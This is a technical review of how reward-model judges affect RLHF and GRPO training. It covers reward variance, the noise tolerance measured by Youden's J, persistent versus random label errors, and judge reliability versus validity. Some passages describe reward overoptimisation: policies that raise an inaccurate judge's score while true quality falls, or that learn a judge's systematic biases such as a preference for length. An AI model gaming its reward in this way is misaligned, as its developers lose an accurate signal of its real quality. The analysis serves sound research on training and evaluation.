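RewardBench's mathematics format, which pairs a human solution with a wrong one from GPT-4 before its alignment training, explained 3%. The human solutions were much shorter, so a judge could do well without checking the mathematics. Pairing a machine-written correct solution with a wrong one from a randomly chosen model explained 82%, and requiring the correct solution to beat nine wrong ones explained 94%. These figures are for one of two policies, and the other's were somewhat lower. Kim and colleagues agree with Wen and colleagues that more responses per prompt make a better test, but found a larger benefit.

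The benchmark designs that best predicted overoptimisation weren't the best at predicting PPO results. One design explained close to 90% of the variation in overoptimisation but only 74% of the variation in results after PPO, where another design reached 83%. A strict score, in which every correct response must beat every wrong one, suited best-of-n, while an average over all the pairs suited PPO better. This makes sense because best-of-n uses only the top response, while PPO learns from all of them.

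Larger training projects have reported similar results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how a family of reasoning models was trained, calls RewardBench a useful proxy but notes that higher scores didn't always lead to better results on Arena-Hard. Its smallest judge, with 7 billion parameters, mostly taught the policy to write longer responses. In *R-Align* (2026), a study of judges that write out their reasoning, accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained models' performance, while a score that also checked the judges' reasons had a correlation of 0.95. The judges' accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether judges respect individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more closely with results from both best-of-n and PPO than other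 benchmarks' scores do.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why equally accurate judges can train such different policies. An error matters little if the policy almost never writes the response, or if the response gets a below-average score anyway and so doesn't become more likely. An error can even help when the policy is likely to write a mediocre response. A correct, middling reward can hold the policy there for a long time, while a reward that is too low pushes it towards something better. Ordinary accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues tried versions of accuracy that weight each wrong ordering by the harm it should do to a particular policy. These usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

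## Why can an accurate judge still be a slow teacher?

Accuracy measures whether a judge scores the better of two responses higher, but not by how much. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the size of that gap affects how far each update moves the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a judge can order every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to write.

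### Same order, different spacing

For a prompt x, let r(x, y) be the judge's score for response y and q(x, y) the response's true quality. Accuracy is the probability that the two agree on the order of a pair:

accuracy = P[ sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(q(x, y) − q(x, y′)) ]

Reward variance is the variance of the judge's scores over the responses that the policy writes to that prompt. If r̄ is the average score and y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy,

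Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

Halving every gap between scores leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts reward variance to a quarter. Reward variance also depends on the policy, since responses that the policy almost never generates contribute little to it.

Suppose a policy writes four responses with equal probability, and two judges both put them in the correct order.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Reward variance |
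|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide judge | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Narrow judge | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.0005 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the response more probable. An update changes that number by the step size times π(y|x) × (r − r̄). With a step size of 1, the wide judge raises the probability of the best response from 25% to 26.9%, and the narrow judge raises it to 25.2%. Both judges move the policy in the same direction, but the narrow judge's update is a tenth as large.

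### Why small gaps slow training

Razin and colleagues' first theorem applies to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. It says that the time needed to raise average quality by any fixed amount is at least proportional to

1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance is measured under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. If it is a thousand times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer.

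The proof starts from the policy gradient, which is the direction and size of the update. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gradient, so only the deviations from r̄ matter. The proof then sorts responses by whether their scores are within some distance c of r̄:

- Responses within c have small deviations. Together they contribute at most 2LJc to the gradient, where L is the maximum response length and J measures how strongly the model's parameters affect its next-token scores.
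- Responses further away can have large deviations, but they must be rare. By Chebyshev's inequality, their total probability is at most Var(r)/c², so they contribute at most 4LJ × Var(r)/c².

Choosing c = Var(r)^(1/3) gives

size of the gradient ≤ 6LJ × Var(r)^(1/3)

A gradient that starts small might grow quickly, so a small initial gradient doesn't prove that training is slow. Razin and colleagues rule out this rapid growth by showing that higher derivatives are small too. The variance grows at a rate at most proportional to Var(r)^(4/3), so if it starts low, it stays low for a long time. During that time, the parameters barely move, and neither the judge's average score nor the true quality can rise much.

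The theorem gives only a minimum time, so it doesn't imply that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025) gives a minimum improvement for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The expected improvement in the judge's score from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, but a higher score may not mean higher quality.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in models trained as agents. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the reward gradient grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest. The gradient from regularisation, which keeps the policy close to its starting point and its outputs varied, was the same in every group. Regularisation therefore dominated the updates on low-variance prompts. Training only on higher-variance prompts improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation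 and coding.

### How a very inaccurate judge can be faster

The second theorem compares two judges. One ranks all possible responses correctly, but its scores are so close together that training can be arbitrarily slow. The other gives a high score to one good response and low scores to the rest, which it ranks in the wrong order. With N possible responses, the second judge can correctly rank only the pairs that include the good response, so its accuracy is at most 2/N, which is 50% for four responses and 0.0002% for a million.

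Training with the second judge nevertheless moves probability quickly to the good response, and true quality rises. This takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the good response's starting probability, so the policy must already produce that response occasionally.

An accurate judge can also be a fast teacher, since the full theorem shows that there are fast and slow judges at almost any level of accuracy. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because a policy that keeps raising an inaccurate judge's score can eventually get worse. For best-of-n, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal, since only the order of the scores counts. Frick and colleagues tested nine judges by training with DPO, which also ignores the spacing of scores and uses only the judge's choice of preferred and rejected responses. This limits what reward variance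 can explain about their results, and closely spaced scores can't be why the Skywork judge produced no improvement.

### Training with a perfect but narrow judge

All these proofs assume exact gradients and infinitely small updates, but real training estimates gradients from a few responses. The proofs that one judge beats another also assume a tabular policy, like the one in the four-response example. Such a policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, so it can't apply what it learns about one response to similar ones.

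Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments with real language models. The reward model ArmoRM served as the ground truth, and the policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They trained five judges on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset, all labelled by ArmoRM. They made a sixth by shrinking ArmoRM's scores a thousandfold on half the prompts, which kept the ranking of responses to each prompt but reduced the variance of their scores.

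They also rescaled each judge's scores to have the same overall variance across 500 prompts with ten responses each. The reward variances below are therefore roughly the share of each judge's variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt.

| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
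| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect judge with shrunken scores raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate judges did. An imperfect judge also did better than ArmoRM itself, but only for the first couple of epochs, or about one pass through the prompts. About three quarters of the variance in ArmoRM's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help training. With longer training, true quality levels off sooner under an imperfect judge and may fall.

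The table below gives correlations across the six judges after one epoch, for this experiment and three reruns. The last column uses a score that averages reward variance and accuracy.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in the judge's score | Variance and gain in true quality | Variance plus accuracy, and gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
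| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the judges' training data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different reward model as the truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Reward variance predicts how fast the judge's own score rises much better than it predicts gains in true quality. Among the five trained judges, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses have a correlation of 0.999, so only the artificial sixth judge helps distinguish their effects. The results show that very low variance can make an accurate judge much less effective for training, but they don't show that variance matters more than accuracy when choosing between typical reward models.

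Multiplying all the scores by a constant may not speed up learning. Razin and colleagues warn that it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient, and it didn't change the trends in their preliminary tests.

### Why the best judge depends on the policy

The third theorem shows that no judge is best for every policy. Suppose two responses are both good. Judge 1 gives the first a score of 1 and everything else −1, while judge 2 does the same for the second. A policy that often writes the first response and almost never the second learns quickly from judge 1. It learns almost nothing from judge 2, which gives it −1 nearly every time. A policy with the opposite habits learns faster from judge 2.

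To test this, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with each of four public reward models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. These are the gains in true quality for the 1-billion-parameter policies:

| Judge | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
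| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different judge came first for each policy, although the top two for Pythia-1B are too close to separate. But with policies of about 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first all three times, once by a margin within the noise. So the best judge sometimes changes with the policy.

Reward variance changed a lot between policies. For GRM-Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.500 on Llama-3.2-1B's responses and 0.261 on the Instruct version's, so a variance measured on one policy may not hold for another.

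### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, a step the theorems don't cover. In the four-response example, both judges then produce the same advantages (+1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34), so the narrow judge is no longer slow. With only two responses per group, the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

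Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation gives a group with tiny differences as much influence as a group with large ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. If the noise variance is 0.01, true quality accounts for 80% of the reward variance in a group whose true variance is 0.04, but less than 4% in a group whose true variance is 0.0004. Both groups have a variance of 1 after the division, so the second group's updates are just as strong but almost entirely noise.

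Coarse scores can have the same problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a group of eight responses where seven tie and one scores a single step higher. The advantages are 2.47 for that response and −0.35 for the others, however small the step is. A judge that gives one response 0.86 and seven others 0.85 would have the same effect as a test that one response passes and seven fail.

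According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation is the step GRPO adds to otherwise equivalent methods, so developers can leave it out. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports a test of this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a trained reward model. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4o, from 48.7% to 52.6%. In mathematics, where the rewards were exact and either 0 or 1, the division made little difference.

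### When every response gets the same score

Rescaling can't help if a judge gives every response in a group the same score, since the judge then contributes nothing to the update.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem, known as saturation, in *Correct Is Not Enough*, where they trained a model to write plans for coding tasks. A second, frozen model turned each plan into code. Half of the reward depended on whether the code passed its tests. The other half was a judge's score for the plan multiplied by how much the plan improved the second model's success rate. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a detailed rubric, gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 logged plans. If the other 27 were scattered at random, about 69% of groups of eight would contain only perfect scores.

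| Reward | Average score on coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 52.28% |
| Tests, plus prompted judge × improvement | 51.54% |
| Tests, plus trained reward model × improvement | 54.89% |
| Tests, plus trained reward model alone | 51.55% |

Using the prompted judge worked no better than using no judge. The trained reward model could separate good plans from flawed ones because it had learned from both kinds for the same problem. It helped, but only when its score was multiplied by the measured improvement. Without that factor, the result was as poor as the saturated judge's, presumably because some plans that look good don't help the model that uses them.

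Adding artificial variance doesn't solve the problem either. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding made-up failures to a group in which every response is correct. Each added failure increases the advantage of the correct responses, but the larger advantages didn't improve performance.

### Spread can be signal or noise

Reward variance includes everything that makes a judge's scores differ within a prompt, both true differences in quality and the judge's errors. Reliability is the share of that variance that is true. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Suppose a small update multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηr), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For each unit of η, true quality then initially rises by

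Cov(r, q) = ρ × SD(r) × SD(q)

Here ρ is the within-prompt correlation between score and quality, and SD is the standard deviation across the policy's responses. The policy therefore learns slowly if either ρ or the SD of the judge's scores is close to zero.

The earlier worked example had a true variance of 0.20 and an error variance of 0.60, which gives a reward variance of 0.80, a ρ of 0.5 and a rate of 0.20. Doubling the error variance raises the reward variance to 1.40 but lowers ρ to 0.38, so the rate stays at 0.20. If training divides by the standard deviation, SD(r) drops out of the formula and the extra error cuts the rate from 0.22 to 0.17.

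RM-Gemma-2B's scores varied widely but were not accurate enough to make it a good teacher. In Razin and colleagues' main comparisons, it had the highest reward variance and the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses for all six policies. Its own score always rose more than any other judge's, but it never produced the largest gain in true quality, and it produced the smallest gain for four of the six policies.

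The same distinction applies to methods that select or create variance. Keeping only high-variance prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, would also favour prompts that a judge scores erratically. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes spreading out the rewards within each group while keeping their average and order. This can strengthen a weak signal, but it doesn't correct pairs that the judge put in the wrong order.

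## How much random error can training absorb?

Many judges return only a pass or a fail, and for these a short calculation shows how random errors affect training. Such a judge can pass a bad response (a false positive) or fail a good one (a false negative). Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, combines the two error rates:

J = share of good responses that pass − share of bad responses that pass

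J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that passes bad responses more often than good ones. Rad and colleagues show, in an idealised model of GRPO, that the sign of J determines whether the policy gets better or worse.

### From J to the update

Suppose a judge passes a share T of good responses and a share F of bad ones, so J = T − F. If a share p of the policy's responses to a prompt is bad, the average reward is

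q = (1 − p)T + pF = T − Jp

A reward that is always 0 or 1 and averages q has a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). After GRPO's normalisation, the expected advantages in a large group are

good responses: (T − q) / σ = Jp / σ

bad responses: (F − q) / σ = −J(1 − p) / σ

The gap between them is J / σ.

A judge that passes 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones has J = 0.5. If half the responses are bad, q is 0.55 and σ is about 0.50, so the gap is about 1.0. A perfect judge's gap would be 2.0, so the noisy judge pushes the policy in the right direction about half as hard. On a harder prompt, where 90% of responses are bad, the noisy judge's gap is still about 1.0, while a perfect judge's rises to 3.3. The perfect judge's gap grows because it passes only the 10% of responses that are good, whereas the noisy judge passes 35% of responses, most of them bad.

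In the simplest case, with one type of good response and one type of bad, the share of bad responses changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size. One factor of p(1 − p) is there because GRPO needs both types in a group to compare them, and the other because a probability near 0 or 1 is hard to move. If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is 0, p doesn't move on average, and if J is below 0, p rises towards 1.

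On this account, random errors slow learning down but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". They estimate the slowdown at roughly 1/J, so training with a judge whose J is 0.5 would take about twice as many steps. That matches the half-and-half prompt above, but the slowdown is larger for very hard or very easy prompts.

The result also assumes that training has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, although developers often add one. With this penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point closer to the starting policy. Random errors can then lower the final quality too.

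### A test on code generation

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They got the correct verdicts from unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected one, then flipped verdicts at random, independently for each response. They did five training runs of 1,410 updates in each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

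| J | Bad responses passed | Good responses failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning. But training stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The collapse at J = −0.1 is much larger than the formula predicts. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening policy may write responses that exceed the length limit. These automatically score zero, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

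The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues attribute this to the speed of learning late in training, but by their own formulas, learning at that stage is faster with a judge that makes no false negatives. The difference in speed early in training explains the result better. On a prompt where 87% of responses are bad, J / σ is 1.55 for the judge that only makes false negatives and 0.68 for the one that only makes false positives, because the many false passes increase σ.

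*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a well-known experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This doesn't fit the theory, which predicts no gain when J = 0. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some blame a side effect of how training limits the size of updates, and others think the model had already seen much of the benchmark. Either way, a gain by this model on this benchmark is weak evidence that a reward was informative.

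### What an average J can hide

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, but teams usually measure J over a whole test set. Suppose the judge with J = 0.5 behaves differently on two classes of prompt, and half the responses to every prompt are bad.

| Prompts | Share of all prompts | Good responses passed | Bad responses passed | J | Advantage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
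| Trick questions | 20% | 40% | 70% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| All | 100% | 80% | 30% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

On trick questions, this judge scores the obvious wrong answer above the correct one. If the policy learned each prompt separately, its accuracy would rise from 50% towards 100% on ordinary prompts and fall towards 0% on trick questions. Overall accuracy would climb to 80%, so a team that tracked only the total would think the run had succeeded. A real policy shares what it learns between prompts, so training on ordinary prompts might improve its answers to trick questions, or training on trick questions might make its other answers worse.

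Pooling responses from different prompts can produce a high J even when the judge can't tell good responses from bad ones to the same prompt. For example, a judge might pass every response to an easy prompt, where 90% are good, and fail every response to a hard prompt, where 10% are good. With equal numbers of responses to each, it passes 90% of all the good responses and 10% of all the bad ones, so the pooled J is 0.8. Within each prompt, every response gets the same reward and J is 0. An overall correlation can mislead in the same way when it comes mostly from differences between prompts. A team should compute J within each prompt, then look at how it varies among them.

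### Errors that change at every visit

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a larger set of noise experiments. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, drawing 16 responses per prompt. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty if a response contained no code block. In the main experiment, each time a prompt came up in training, there was a fixed chance, drawn independently of earlier visits, that every test result for all 16 responses would flip between pass and fail.

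Flipping a whole group changes each reward r to 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. If this happens with probability e, the expected advantage is

(1 − e)A + e(−A) = (1 − 2e)A

where A is the advantage without noise. The direction stays right up to a noise rate of 50%. The scores below are averages of two evaluations late in training, on 90 held-out problems. The model scored 0.487 before training.

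| Noise rate | Expected advantage, compared with clean | Late score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 80% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At all noise rates tested up to 20%, the estimated loss was under one point. However, the interval at 20% includes a loss of about three points, and the intervals cover only variation between training runs, not the choice of the 90 problems. The estimates are also for an average over test results, not the share of problems solved completely. At 40% noise, the best share solved completely on the first attempt was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% with clean rewards, but the shares were equal with 16 attempts per problem.

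Whole-group flips are also the least harmful kind of noise that Plesner and colleagues tried. The next table shows the best score during training for different placements of the errors, all at a 10% noise rate.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
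| All results for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors made separately for each response lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, while most errors shared by the whole group lowered it by about 1 point. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern is the same for both models and has a plausible explanation. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct. Flipping the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so the policy still learns nothing from it. Flipping each response separately, with a 10% chance, produces at least one false failure in 81% of such groups. If there is exactly one, that response gets an advantage of about −3.9 even though it is correct. These false signals cancel out over many groups, but until then they obscure the real ones.

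The noise that harms training least is also the least realistic. A judge would probably not prefer all the wrong programs one time a prompt comes up and all the right ones the next. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

The experiments also included two real judges, language models that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, against 0.900 with clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and it fell to 0.652 by the end of training while the rewards from that judge were still rising. Each result comes from one run. Both judges passed over 90% of correct results, so a low rate of false negatives wasn't enough to ensure good training.

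Other experiments with random flips show that tolerance varies a lot between models. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study used a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, both of which make it harder for a noisy run to catch up.

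### Errors that stay the same

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They started from an earlier claim that a model trained entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems did nearly as well as one trained on right answers. The wrong answers came from the model itself, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhu and Kang read 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

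They then screened the whole dataset with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a second language model, and examined samples by hand. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong labels turned out to be right. Removing these left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them gave accuracies 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct labels, across three sets of competition problems. This was no better than rewarding any response that put its answer in a box. Training on random numbers as labels was worse still, and left the model less accurate than before training.

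The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang think training reinforced the model's own mistakes. The model's average reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the right ones, since the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. Its responses also became less varied.

Zhu and Kang found similar damage from natural errors in BIRD, a dataset with human-written reference queries for training models to turn questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples they checked. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

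*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found more tolerance for fixed errors. It replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, results stayed close to those from training on correct labels in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science. Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems. The Llama models fitted wrong labels almost as fast as right ones, which suggests that they were memorising answers.

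### Why the results seem to clash

Part of the disagreement comes from different amounts of noise. Zhu and Kang's headline figure is for labels that are all wrong. With 10% of labels wrong, the loss was 1.5 points, which is well inside Plesner and colleagues' interval for 10% noise. The tasks, models and measures also differ, so a one-point gap means little.

The larger difference appears as training continues. Suppose a judge reverses 20% of its verdicts on 1,000 prompts, always for a whole group at once, and training visits each prompt ten times. The average J is 0.6 whether the errors change at every visit or stay fixed. If they change, a typical prompt gets eight correct updates and two reversed ones. Only about six of the 1,000 prompts get more reversed updates than correct ones, and more visits would reduce that number. If the errors are fixed, 800 prompts get ten correct updates and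 200 get ten reversed ones, and more visits reinforce the wrong behavior on those 200.

A wrong answer key works much like the trick questions above. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, the wrong answer in the key 30% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. No correct response passes, but half of the incorrect ones do, so J is −0.5. The harm depends on how often the policy gives the answer in the key. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy's responses can reach it and inactive if they can't. No response matches an inactive label, so J is 0 and the only harm is a wasted prompt. The same study found that accuracy on correctly and wrongly labelled problems rises together early in training and separates later, which would be expected if the policy learns general skills first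 and individual labels afterwards.

Fixed errors aren't always worse than changing ones. When half of all verdicts flip at random, J is 0 on every prompt and the model has nothing to learn from. Plesner and colleagues' runs collapsed at that rate. When half of the prompts have fixed, wrong labels, the other half still have J = 1. At that noise rate, the five modified training methods that Zhu and Kang tried ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, a much smaller loss. Gupta and Joshi also explain the difference between these studies by the type of error.

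### Where each error sits among the variance components

Rerun noise is the error that changes each time training visits a prompt. Each visit acts as another rerun, so training averages this noise out without extra judging calls. Error that stays the same across visits comes from the judge's bias toward particular responses, called the response-by-judge component. Its effect on training depends on how broadly each bias applies.

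| Error | Component | What averages it out | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the judge runs again | Rerun noise | More visits, more responses | Slower learning |
| Quirk about one exact wording | Response × judge | More responses, since the policy rarely repeats itself word for word | Slower learning |
| Wrong answer key for one prompt | Response × judge, shared by all responses with that answer | Only another source of labels | Learns the wrong answer to that prompt |
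| Liking for a kind of response, such as a confident opening | Response × judge, shared across prompts | Only judges without that liking | Learns the habit everywhere |

An ordinary G-study treats each response as a separate draw, so it would combine the last three rows into a single component. A judge whose errors would average out can therefore have the same generalizability coefficient as one whose errors the policy would learn. To tell them apart, a team would have to record features of the responses, such as the final answer, length or style, and check whether the judge's errors correlate with those features.

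At temperature 0, a language model's output hardly varies, so rerunning a judge repeats almost all of its errors. Plesner and colleagues ran both of their model-based judges at this setting, so nearly all of those judges' errors were persistent. This may be one reason why the controlled experiments with changing noise are a poor guide to the 4-billion-parameter judge's result. Errors also cluster by prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of groups of eight responses in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within a group, although part of this may reflect how hard the prompts were.

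The last row of the table is the most worrying because the effect carries over to new prompts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that when a checker's false positives depended on something in the response, neither the initial error rate nor J predicted how training would end. A policy can trigger such errors more often as it trains, so J changes too.

### Why noise corrections miss persistent errors

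If a team knows a judge's error rates, it can try to correct for them. Write r* for the true verdict, 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. When errors depend only on r*, the judge's average reward is F + J r*, so the corrected reward

(r − F) / J

equals r* on average. Under GRPO, subtracting F makes no difference because the group mean removes it anyway. What remains is division by J, and this too would cancel if it came before the division by the standard deviation, so the correction has to come afterwards. For the judge with J = 0.5, it doubles every update. Egashira and colleagues describe one correction of this family, by Cai and colleagues, as effectively a change in learning rate.

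Raising the learning rate is a sensible remedy if every prompt has the same positive J, but it does harm where J is negative. On the trick questions, the advantage gap was −0.6. Dividing it by the average J of 0.5 makes it −1.2, so the policy learns the wrong answers twice as fast. To avoid this, the correction would need a separate J for each prompt or kind of response, and anyone who could estimate those values would already know which verdicts to distrust. When J is small, the division also magnifies the remaining noise.

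The published results mostly fit this. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from Cai and colleagues' methods with real verifiers, and up to 6.7 points from El Mansouri and colleagues' method with reward models. The gain was much larger for an artificial, persistent error, in which a checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which needs only the false negative rate, raised the score there from 20.4 to 31.2. But false negatives alone can never make J negative, so a larger step still goes in the right direction.

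Zhu and Kang trained models with half the labels wrong and gave the forward correction the true noise rates, which a real team wouldn't know. The forward correction didn't consistently improve on plain GRPO. Models trained with it on the uncorrected database queries scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. Only new information about individual labels can fix this kind of error. Zhu and Kang got that information by rechecking the labels, and *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* reports better reasoning at various noise rates from a method that repairs suspect labels during training.

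## What happens when the judge's errors are systematic?

Training averages out random errors, but a policy learns any error that its judge makes consistently across prompts. A generalizability coefficient computed from judge scores can't detect such an error because it measures reliability, which is how well scores repeat from one measurement to the next. A highly reliable judge can still have very low validity, meaning that its scores barely follow true quality.

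### Repeatable but wrong

Suppose a judge scores responses only by length, with one point for every hundred words. Reruns would give identical scores, and so would a second judge with the same preference. A G-study of these scores would find no error and give a coefficient of 1, because the formulas count every stable difference between responses as signal. But the scores would correlate with quality only as much as length does, and that correlation might be zero.

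Reliability sets an upper limit on validity, because a judge's correlation with true quality can't exceed the square root of its reliability coefficient. But a judge with a reliability coefficient of 1 can still have any correlation with true quality.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for this gap in real judges. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, with 118 runs and about 541,000 judgments. They measured repeatability by having the judges evaluate each pair three to five times at temperature 0, without reusing stored replies. They measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and recording how far one position's share of wins was from one half.

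| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16 judges in both tests. It was also the most biased, picking the response in one position about 69% of the time even though each response appeared there equally often.

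A team can reduce position bias by judging every pair in both orders. It can't do the same for length, because changing a response's length changes the response itself. The team needs reference labels to tell whether a preference for longer responses is a mistake.

The length judge is hypothetical. All 21 real judges had a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict, though Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions and warn against generalising. These correlations are surprisingly low. Always picking the longer response matched 59.8% of the human votes in Frick and colleagues' data, so a judge that agrees with people should show some preference for length.

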